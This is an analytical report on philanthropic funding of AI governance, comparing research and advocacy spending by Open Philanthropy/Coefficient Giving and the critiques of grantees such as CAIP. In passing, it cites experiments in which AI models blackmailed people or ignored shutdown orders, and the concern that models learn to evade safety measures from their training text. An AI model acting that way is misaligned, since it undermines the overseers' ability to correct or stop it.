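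Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, came closer to a judgement on the field. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says that the field has built "real capacity" but lacks the political and organisational infrastructure to protect it and use it well. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks by itself, dozens of organisations each worked out their own response, duplicating effort, missing opportunities and contradicting one another in public.

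About a third of the $1.16 million in grants it describes went towards fixing this. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to run coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. The criticism resembles the complaint that the field was not ready for sudden demand. But even if the coordinator is now overdue, funders may have been right to pay for the organisations first, because a coordinator is useful only once there are organisations to coordinate.

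### Sorting the verdicts

None of these speakers says that funders spent too little on AI governance before 2023. The table groups the main statements by kind of judgement and shows what each covers.

| Judgement | Speaker and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow | Cotra, 2023 | Technical safety grants in 2022–2023; staffing of all catastrophic-risk teams in 2023 |
| Too slow | Hazell, 2026 | Assessment of governance proposals, 2023–2026 |
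| Too slow | Muehlhauser, 2026 | Hiring of AI grantmakers, at present |
| Too slow | Moskovitz, 2024 | Finding other donors, probably 2022–2024 |
| Too slow | Tuna, 2026 | Lead poisoning, from 2019 |
| Nearest to "about right" | Muehlhauser, 2024–2025 | Results of years of policy work, without a judgement on pace |
| Nearest to "about right" | Tuna, 2026 | The decision to start funding AI safety in 2015 |
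| Wrong kind | Tallinn, 2023 | Investment in AI companies |
| Wrong kind | Coefficient Giving's appeal for founders | Gaps in the field after ten years of grants |
| No verdict on the years before 2023 | Founders Pledge and the European AI & Society Fund, both 2026 | Their own recent grants |

Most of the statements about staffing came with a job advertisement. Cotra, Muehlhauser and Lawsen were hiring, and Hazell wanted more people to consider the career. Recruiters have good reason to stress a shortage that readers can help fix but no particular reason to discuss grants made in 2018, so their silence about that period is weak evidence that they were content with it.

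Muehlhauser said in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. A month later a commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email for the same jobs, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Both statements can be true if very few applicants met the standard, in which case the size of the shortage depends on a standard Coefficient Giving sets itself.

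Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that limited grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new money for years. But it discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer, and that the guide draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff. The guide therefore does more to spread Coefficient Giving's view than to confirm it.

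The governance programme's leadership has also changed less than the technical programme's. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, Muehlhauser joined as a researcher in 2015 and now leads its grants on AI governance and international policy, as he already did in 2020. Berger published his criticism of technical safety spending after that programme's leadership had changed. A new head can call the earlier pace too slow without criticising their own decisions, but the governance programme has not had a new head.

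Hazell could be more critical than the others because he had left Coefficient Giving, but he had moved to another AI safety funder, the Astralis Foundation, and was still enthusiastic about his former employer. He said that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to publish, and suggested that people considering the job ask grantmakers about them in private. The public record may therefore understate what the early governance grants achieved.

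## Grantees and critics on research, talent and advocacy

Grant applicants judge the funders more harshly than the funders judge themselves. The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. In May and June 2025 he published a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, arguing that donors had funded too much research and too little advocacy.

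Green-Lowe (2025) wrote that warnings from people such as the researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no advocates to promote one, "so the opportunity was wasted". He thought donors were right to fund research a decade ago, because a new field needs abstract work first. His criticism is therefore that they changed the mix of grants too late, though he did not say in which year they should have done it.

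### A critic who needed the money

Green-Lowe's first post also asked for donations, because CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. By the last post, CAIP had ceased operations.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. In its launch announcement, CAIP credited private donors and Lightspeed Grants, the programme that Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to support. Green-Lowe was CAIP's legislative director at the time. CAIP later named individual donors as its main supporters and acknowledged seed money through an organisation that Tallinn sponsored.

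CAIP said at its launch that it was short of money, and it had to raise more before it could hire more staff. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and that recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours while raising the money for one took only an hour. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down.

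In its rejection letter, which Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. It also said several good advocacy groups were now competing for too few donors. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's, who also wants more money for advocacy, came to put more of the blame on CAIP itself. The colleague said CAIP had hired too quickly and given people roles that didn't suit them, and that disagreements about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early.

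### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates were working on AI governance in the United States in 2025. He used relevant organisations' websites and people's LinkedIn profiles to sort staff by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what the rest of their organisation did.

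He left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. He also left out British groups and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The table shows how much these exclusions matter.

| Count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With all ten CAIP staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
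| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With his allowance for researchers' own advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

The imbalance remains after all of these changes. But Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names, so few people can check how he classified them. His list could still count someone at CSET as a researcher even if they spend much of the week briefing officials.

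He also excluded government employees and organisations that recruit or train people, which leaves out much of what Open Philanthropy was trying to fund. For example, a fellow placed in a senator's office by a training programme appears in neither column. The count covers staff in 2025, whoever paid them, so it isn't evidence of how any one funder divided its money before 2023.

By his former colleague's rough estimate, less than 2% of the money in publicly listed AI safety grants seemed to go to direct advocacy. Funders don't publish every grant, so the true share was probably between 1% and 15%. The 2% figure is much lower than the advocates' 22% share of Green-Lowe's headcount, partly because the dollar estimate also includes technical research.

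### Why the ratio might matter

Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but if there is only one builder, a second builder helps more than a better map. In his view, governance research improves the world only if an advocate takes it to somebody with power. He ranked work by how far it is from improving the world. Passing a law is at level zero, lobbying for it at one, drafting it at two, commenting on a proposal at three and general theory at four. He thought too much of the field's research was near level four.

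He also expressed the argument as a formula, in which the value of governance work is roughly Q × P, the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy. If, for illustration, each grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, an even split of staff would produce the most value, and a split of 3.6 to 1 would produce about 68% as much. Green-Lowe thinks the real loss is greater because the field already has more good ideas than its advocates can promote, so another paper adds almost nothing to Q.

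Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty is in effect doubt about whether Q is positive, since stronger advocacy makes the result worse when Q is negative. The two men disagree mainly about when anyone could be confident that Q was positive.

Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 the time for doubt had passed. He wanted developers to get a second opinion, for instance from an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. If the proposals had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life was worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion. But this calculation assumes the point in dispute, that the rules would reduce the risk.

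It also doesn't show that Muehlhauser was wrong in 2021. Much of Green-Lowe's evidence, such as experiments in which AI models blackmailed people or ignored orders to shut down, appeared after 2023. In 2019, a funder deciding whether to pay for lobbying had theoretical arguments for these dangers but little experimental evidence.

### Policies without a champion

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to the people who could adopt them. He dated three of them to before 2023. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested applying product liability law to AI. In 2020 GovAI proposed that AI companies commit in advance to sharing most of any enormous profits they make. In 2021 the legal research group LawAI suggested that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition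 law for meeting to agree on safety standards.

These two proposals are the best evidence in the series that research was ahead of advocacy before ChatGPT. The profit-sharing clause required a company to change its charter, and the promise about competition law required a letter from one official, so neither had to wait for Congress to take an interest in AI. As far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had drafted either document even by 2025. A small grant to a lawyer in 2021 could have paid for both drafts, with little risk of locking in a bad law. It is unclear whether a company or the Justice Department would have signed them, and neither document resembles the licensing and testing rules that policymakers were discussing in 2023.

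One reader, who disclaimed any expertise in policy, replied that a field should produce many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas will turn out to be harmful or impractical. The reader judged only three of the eleven clearly good and important, and could not tell whether visas for AI researchers or compulsory insurance would help or hurt. Green-Lowe answered that he did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on the ideas.

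He also argued that people learn things from drafting that they don't learn from reading. When CAIP wrote its model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. CAIP considered NIST, the federal standards agency, but learned from talking to its employees that it did not regulate companies and did not want to start. If drafting can settle questions like this, waiting to draft until research is finished may prolong the uncertainty that was the reason for waiting.

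### Who judges an advocate's application

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because they had hired researchers. He looked up the careers of AI grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures. He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience. Counting a borderline case as half an expert and minor experience as 15% of one, he arrived at about five political experts and 19 researchers.

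He devised these weights himself, and some of the borderline cases were vacancies at Longview. He also could not include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous evaluators. Still, one definite expert is very few for five funders. He noted that Open Philanthropy hired an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP. He thought funders should have recruited such people much sooner, since AI regulation was in the headlines throughout 2023.

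Green-Lowe found no AI safety grantmaker who had previously made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. The closest match was a Longview employee who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade but did not work on AI. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping American counties run grant competitions for homelessness services, with published scoring rules, and he wanted AI funders to adopt a similar system.

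Green-Lowe sent drafts of his last two posts to all five funders. They corrected some facts, he wrote, but did not change his main conclusions. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told him no functional fund had formal criteria, and he responded with examples of foundations that did. Another grantmaker worried that if funders scored lobbyists on their number of meetings, lobbyists would hold hundreds of pointless ones. Open Philanthropy published criteria for governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them "holistically".

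Formal scores might not have helped advocacy much. Green-Lowe's former colleague complained that funders already favoured groups with quick, concrete results, which put lobbyists at a disadvantage because their work may succeed only when a crisis arrives. A scoring system based on meetings held or bills amended could make that disadvantage worse. Such a system would also have been hard to design in 2018, when almost nobody was lobbying Congress about catastrophic AI risks and funders had few past results to compare.

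### The advocacy Open Philanthropy did fund

Open Philanthropy funded some policy advocacy. In a forum discussion of the European Union's December 2023 agreement on its AI Act, an employee named two recipients, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Sam Hammond, an economist and policy writer. The employee wrote that both had a strong record of explaining policy ideas to important audiences and understood the problems that a policy had to solve. The employee did not say when they received the grants, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy funded them before 2023.

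Writing in a personal capacity, the employee liked more advocacy projects than they thought Open Philanthropy should fund, because its bar was higher and it was sometimes not the right funder. The employee praised CAIP, among other groups, more than a year before Open Philanthropy turned it down. The employee worried most about advocates who win quick victories with bad arguments, and thought that some of the most useful advocacy "looks a lot like research", such as a clear account of a danger that only specialists understand.

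Tax law gives American donors another reason to prefer research. An ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as CAIP, can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it. Private foundations face tighter rules and may not earmark grants for lobbying.

The tax difference can be large. Under the federal rules for 2026, someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $658,750. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million and would have to do about 50% more good to be as attractive. This example leaves out state taxes and gifts of shares, and the rules were different before 2023. Open Philanthropy cited "less favorable tax treatment" when it rejected CAIP, although in August 2024 it had supported another lobbying group,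 Americans for Responsible Innovation, with $3 million.

The law also does not explain why advocacy is so hard to find in the earlier grant records. A charity can publish research that favours one policy if it presents the facts fully and fairly. It can also brief journalists, run seminars and do some lobbying. Open Philanthropy had been funding campaigners for new housing since 2015, so it knew how to fund advocacy.

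### The complaint that it had too much influence

In 2023 the press made nearly the opposite complaint. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing rules would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

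Berger answered that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed with one another and that he wanted other funders to join the field. A participant in a later forum discussion added that Horizon is non-partisan and places fellows with both parties.

Both complaints can be partly right. Fellows can promote a funder's ideas inside government while no organised group outside is pressing for a particular bill. But if Horizon's fellows mattered as much as its critics believed, Green-Lowe exaggerated how unprepared the field was in 2023. He is right that it lacked a bill and a lobby, but some lawmakers had staff who understood the subject.

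The criticism also made advocacy riskier to fund. The Open Philanthropy employee wrote that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how much the organisation could reveal without undermining its partners. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a funder considered lobbying and decided against it or was never interested.

After CAIP closed, a forum commenter suspected that ties to AI companies had subtly biased Open Philanthropy's leaders against funding pressure on those companies, though the commenter did not doubt their sincerity. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP and other lobbying groups despite Tallinn's stake in Anthropic, so such ties don't rule out funding advocacy.

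Donors outside the large funders have also disagreed about which grantees deserve money. In the post *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor listed both CSET and Horizon among the groups they would not fund. A reader replied with a roughly opposite ranking, but admitted relying mostly on other people's judgement.

### Would earlier advocacy have helped?

CAIP published its model bill ten months after it was founded and reached its full size of ten people nine months later. On a similar schedule, a group like it founded in mid-2021 could have had a bill by spring 2022 and a full team by early 2023, just before Congress became interested. At CAIP's later budget, the group would have cost $1.6 million a year, about one seventh of the known governance grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy could have afforded that, so the serious objections are about whether the group would have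 found good staff and a good policy.

Advocacy staff would have been hard to find. Green-Lowe observed that the people most worried about AI were philosophers and computer scientists, who seldom know how to work with Congress. According to his former colleague, more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research in 2025, but none trained them for advocacy. Most working advocates had more than ten years' experience. A funder that had started an advocacy fellowship in 2018 might have had a handful of capable lobbyists by 2023, who could have waited to campaign until they had a policy they trusted.

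A ready-made bill might still have failed. CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to strengthen their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but the same Congress was sitting in spring 2023, so his explanation weakens his claim that the field wasted a real chance to pass a law then. Better preparation might have had more effect on the White House's executive order or the voluntary promises that companies made that year, although Donald Trump later cancelled the order.

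Green-Lowe denied that early lobbying would have provoked avoidable opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety campaign. He argued that companies will notice a bill whenever someone introduces it, because bills take months to pass. On this view, waiting only deprives advocates of practice.

But opponents can grow stronger with time. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $2.99 million in 2025. An earlier campaign would have faced a weaker OpenAI, which supports Green-Lowe's argument. That support is weaker if the increase was partly a reaction to attempts at regulation, as it may have been. OpenAI's business was also growing quickly, and the spending figures don't show how much of the increase came from each cause.

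The policy writer Anton Leicht raised a different danger, that a conspicuous defeat makes later bills harder to pass. If even California would not enact a modest safety law, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. Events since California's 2024 veto mostly count against this view. State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the vetoed bill, returned with a narrower one that became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, co-sponsored Wiener's narrower bill and worked closely with the people who wrote New York's. But there was also a backlash. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to block state regulation of AI.

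Legislators have also become more willing to discuss the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 members of Congress who have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence or the loss of human control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. Advocates may deserve some of the credit, but AI also became much more capable and better known in those years. In late 2024, Green-Lowe was still meeting congressional staff who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. People could explain gaps like this without a settled view on licensing, and a funder could have paid them to do so before 2023 with little risk of promoting a harmful law.

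## Testing the judgments against earlier and later spending

Grant records provide a partial check on funders' and critics' claims. Berger said Open Philanthropy's grants had outgrown its staff and its grantees were ready for the debates of 2023. Green-Lowe said donors had paid for too much research and too little advocacy. Open Philanthropy's spending since 2023 is also evidence, because it now spends several times as much on AI as it did in 2024.

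### Money per member of staff

Berger wrote that catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while programme staff doubled. The average staff member was therefore handling more than 3.5 times as much money in 2022 as in 2019.

A 3.5-fold increase doesn't mean 3.5 times as much work for each person. Suppose a team of ten makes 40 grants of $1 million, and three years later a team of twenty makes 140 grants of $2 million. The money has grown sevenfold, from $40 million to $280 million, but each person now investigates seven grants a year instead of four, an increase of 75%. Whether the team can handle the growth also depends on whether it had time to spare in 2019 or was already behind on its applications.

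For governance alone, the answer depends on the measure.

| Known governance grants | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount awarded | $55.0 million | $11.1 million | Down 80% |
| Amount awarded, without CSET | $0 | $11.1 million | No ratio, because it starts at zero |
| Amount spent, if CSET spent its money evenly | $14.6 million | $25.7 million | 1.8 times |
| Number of grants | 1 | 8 | 8 times |

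The eightfold rise is measured from a single grant, the one that launched CSET. There were fewer grants in 2022 than the fourteen made in 2020, although the list for 2022 may be incomplete. With CSET included, governance funding grew far more slowly than the whole portfolio, so most of the portfolio's sevenfold increase must have come from other programmes.

Berger did not say how many staff worked on governance. If that team also doubled, each member handled slightly less money in 2022 than in 2019 on the even-spending measure, but four times as many grants. The governance records therefore neither confirm nor refute his regret about hiring. For that team, the evidence is his own statement and, for the years after 2023, accounts such as Hazell's of proposals left waiting.

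### Grantees in the events of 2023

Berger supported his claim about readiness with four events from 2023: the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, the British summit, the American executive order, and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. He compared the dialogue to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament. He named a grantee only for the statement and wrote that "other grantees" contributed to the rest.

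The Center for AI Safety published the statement, so its part is easy to document. But the center is not among the recipients of the governance grants counted up to the end of 2022, and Berger didn't say when Open Philanthropy first funded it. The statement was also only one sentence long. Leading researchers used it to declare publicly that the danger was serious, which may have moved politicians to act, but it contained no proposals for legislation.

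CSET had received 86% of the counted money, yet Berger tied it to none of the four events. In a footnote about disagreements among grantees, he mentions that several CSET researchers supported the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy also funded, opposed them. The controls date mainly from October 2022, so the best case for CSET's influence may come from the year before the surge, and from national security, the subject it was set up to study.

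The footnote gives another example. Andrew Lohn of CSET argued that AI companies' spending on computing power was growing more slowly and might soon level off, while researchers at Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy also funds, expected it to keep rising steeply. An official who asked both groups how fast AI would improve would have received very different answers. The expertise Open Philanthropy funded is useful to a government even when experts disagree, but it did not amount to an agreed plan.

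Two other organisations had a documented part in that year's debate. The Horizon Institute had fellows in government, and GovAI researchers led the survey of 51 experts. But a fellow's presence in a senator's office doesn't show what the senator would have done without one, and the survey doesn't show that any government acted on it.

Berger's list also contains only contributions. Judging whether the field was ready for sudden demand would also require a record of the requests it couldn't meet, such as a ministry's request for draft legislation that no one could supply. Funders could ask officials whom they called and who was able to help, but none has published such an inquiry. Even a good result would not show whether doubling the money would have made the field twice as prepared.

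### Shares by kind of work

Excluding CSET, about 60% of the known governance money through 2022 went to research and policy analysis, 30% to training and field building, and 10% to seminars and standards. Counting the large 2022 grant to MIT raises research's share to 77%. The share for training is probably too low.

Green-Lowe estimated that advocates made up 22% of staff in the American field in 2025. The earlier records contain no grants made mainly for campaigning, so if 22% was too low in 2025, the mix before 2023 was further from what he wanted.

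A broader definition of advocacy could include the Wilson Center's seminars for people in Washington, which cost about $1.3 million, and the $510,000 for safety standards. Together these make up the 10% of spending outside CSET, still less than half of Green-Lowe's figure. Counting some of CSET's work would make much more difference. If about a quarter of it consisted of briefing officials, and briefings count as advocacy, the share for the whole portfolio reaches 22%, though nobody has published how CSET's staff divided their time. But Green-Lowe wanted people to press Congress for binding rules, which a think tank's briefings seldom do. His narrower complaint, that almost no money went to groups seeking a particular law, holds under either definition.

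The mix has changed since. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a late 2025 profile of Tuna and Moskovitz, reports that the couple were increasing grants for AI safety, including for policy advocacy and lobbying. The change was less visible to applicants, because Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, opened in 2024, invited research projects, training programmes, requests for general support and "other projects", with no category for advocacy. It did ask for policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement, which comes close to the drafting that Green-Lowe found missing. Advocates could apply under another heading, but they had to guess whether the funder was interested.

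### An illustration of underspending

None of these tests shows whether Open Philanthropy spent too little. Its own assumptions offer one way to approach the question, but only for catastrophic risks as a whole, so the following is an illustration, not an estimate for AI governance.

Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns by default, which makes the value of the last dollar proportional to the opportunities available divided by the money spent on them. If both are set at 1 in 2019, the last dollar of that year is also worth 1. Spending had reached 7 by 2022. If opportunities grew by 50% a year, they had reached about 3.4, so the last dollar of 2022 was worth 3.4 ÷ 7, or about 0.48. A dollar moved from 2022 to 2019 would then have done about twice as much good.

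The same formula gives the best division of money between the two years. Open Philanthropy spent 1 unit in 2019 and 7 in 2022. On these assumptions, it would have achieved the most by dividing the same total in proportion to the opportunities, with about 1.8 units in 2019 (83% more than it spent) and 6.2 in 2022 (12% less).

The result depends on how fast opportunities grew, and Berger's estimate of 50% a year may not fit 2019 to 2022. If opportunities grew by 91% a year instead, they kept pace with spending and there was no gap.

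It also assumes that organisations in 2019 could have used the extra money. If the field could have used only 20% more than it received, further dollars would have achieved little, and the right amount for 2019 would have been 1.2 units instead of 1.8. Some outside evidence supports such a limit. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications when he first evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He found an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025. Muehlhauser reported a similar scarcity in 2021 from a different funder, so the two accounts support each other. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers more than governance, and Zvi was judging the applications that arrived, not the projects that someone could have started.

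The funding bar complicates the example further, because the formula can reveal a mismatch between two years but not which year's spending was wrong. If Open Philanthropy had funded everything above a fixed bar in both years, its spending would have grown only 3.4 times, about half as much as it did. The additional growth could mean that it spent too little in 2019 and was catching up, or that it lowered its bar in the FTX years and spent too much in 2022.

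Berger admits that the bar fell, but he also wrote that catastrophic-risk projects vary widely in cost-effectiveness, with some very far above the bar and others very far below. A change in the bar therefore affects spending on them much less than spending on global health, where more projects are close to the bar. If so, a modest fall in the bar explains only part of the extra growth, and catching up becomes a likelier explanation for the rest. The variation also suggests that returns diminish faster than logarithmically. If doubling the money cut the value of the last dollar to a quarter instead of a half, the last dollar of 2019 was worth about four times as much as the last dollar of 2022.

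For governance alone, the formula can give the opposite answer. If CSET spent its money evenly, governance spending grew about 1.8 times between 2019 and 2022. If governance opportunities also grew as fast as those in the rest of the portfolio, the last governance dollar was worth nearly twice as much in 2022 as in 2019, and Open Philanthropy underspent in the later year. But CSET had only just begun hiring in 2019. If it spent half as much that year as an even spread implies, governance spending roughly kept pace with opportunities. The result depends on CSET's first-year spending and on a growth rate that nobody has measured for governance, so this method is not a reliable basis for judging the programme.

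### Spending after 2023

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published an update from the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants, who had been in the job for 18 months. The update gives the following commitments.

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
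| AI governance | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The description of that work does not mention governance. According to Berger's 2026 letter, technical safety research accounted for $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, which leaves $122 million and $194 million for everything else. That remainder may include some governance grants, but the update does not list its contents, so treating the rise from $168 million to $1 billion as growth in governance funding is a guess. The clearest statement about governance is in Coefficient Giving's request for proposals, which says the funder expects its giving in that area to keep growing in 2026.

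That request also reflects the staff shortage. When it opened in July 2024, Hazell (2024) wrote in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* that the team hoped to accept applications indefinitely but might have to pause if it lacked the staff to assess them. The team closed the request on 25 January 2026 as it turned to creating projects itself, though it expected to open other governance requests later.

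The team did not close the call for lack of money. Good governance proposals may still have been scarce, since the team would presumably have kept the call open if it had been receiving many excellent ones. But the team also said it was excited about what it had funded, and it may have closed the call because it found recruiting founders a better use of its time than reading applications.

The technical team's request, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, announced plans to spend about $40 million in five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The general governance request named no total, which may have kept some proposals small, since applicants use a published budget to judge how ambitious to be. It also stated that a first grant would typically be between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations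 with several broad aims. A narrower call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant for better tests of what AI systems can do, and closed in April 2025.

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was seeking founders of ambitious new AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, for technical safety and the "surrounding infrastructure". This is a large change of method in under a year, though the funder had not relied entirely on waiting for proposals even in 2019, as the launch of CSET shows.

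Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and staff have shortened their investigations. The funder approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Under the governance request, an applicant could wait three weeks for an answer to the initial form and another three to learn whether an investigation would begin. Grants are also larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation. Two of the few earlier ones went to CSET.

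These changes are relevant to Berger's regret about hiring. If one approval is enough in 2026, Open Philanthropy could perhaps have eased the shortage of 2019 to 2022 by removing steps, without recruiting anyone. But shorter investigations let more bad grants through. The quickest decision in the update concerns mathematicians, and that risk is easier to accept for mathematics than for a campaign that might produce a harmful law.

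The renewal for Epoch AI is closer to governance. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended $68 million over three years for the group, which publishes data on AI progress and plans to roughly triple its capacity. That is more than double what the funder gave Epoch AI over the previous four years, so the annual rate is at least 2.7 times as high. Because that support goes back only to about 2022, the renewal can't show that Open Philanthropy should have given Epoch AI more in 2019, though it may show that a larger grant in 2023 would have been worthwhile.

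Not every programme has grown. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving began to wind down its Forecasting Fund. It also warned applicants to its call for proposals on AI for forecasting that it would fund fewer projects than it had announced.

### Watney's team

Coefficient Giving also recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work in Washington. In his 2026 essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney announced a new team to strengthen the institutions, inside and outside government, that will have to deal with powerful AI.

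He expects policy to change in bursts. Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States created NASA, DARPA (a military research agency) and a large education programme, and it wrote most of its modern biosecurity rules soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Nobody can predict what will set off the next burst, so he wants policies ready beforehand, with legislative language drafted and relationships with congressional staff in place. Otherwise, he warns, politicians will act in panic, pass symbolic laws or adopt rules written by the industry.

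Green-Lowe made much the same complaint about spring 2023. Watney was writing about future crises and did not judge earlier grants, but his reasoning also applies to 2018. He compares the precaution to buying a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire, though how much to spend still depends on the chance of a fire.

Watney also gives reasons for the caution that Muehlhauser showed before 2023. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers agreed that companies should include alignment research in the text used to train models, so that the models would understand what people want. The emerging view is the opposite, because models can learn from the same text how to evade safety measures. A law based on the earlier consensus would have been hard to undo. He therefore favours measures that would help under many forecasts. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,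 the federal body that assesses advanced models, about $84 million a year, which he thinks has essentially no downside.

This is a way around Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether an intervention would help or harm. Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning when it launched CSET, so Watney's plan partly continues the early strategy. The plan focuses more on Congress and extends to subjects such as children's safety and employment, some of which the funder had neglected. It also adds legislative preparation, which is missing from the records before 2023.

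Watney expects people to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving has complained of this for years, including during the expansion. In 2026, lukeprog said that it "routinely" ends hiring rounds with fewer recruits than it planned.

### Why more spending now is not an admission

Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown about sixfold in two years. That growth alone doesn't show that the old budget was too small, though Berger did say so about technical safety in 2024. Conditions have changed, so a funder can have good reasons to spend more now even if its earlier spending was right.

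Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast covered the next twenty years. The head of its AI grants now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing rapid technical progress, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and personal daily use of the technology. A funder should save part of its money for later if it expects decades of useful work, but not if it expects only a few years.

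The available money has also changed since the losses of 2022. By late 2025, according to Forbes India, Moskovitz was worth about $11 billion, and he and Tuna had roughly another $10 billion in their foundation. They had given away more than $600 million in the latest fiscal year. At that rate, the $21 billion would last about 35 years even if it earned nothing, which is hard to reconcile with expecting transformative AI this decade.

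New donors may also add to later spending. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That forecast covered all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, partly on making society resilient to AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024.

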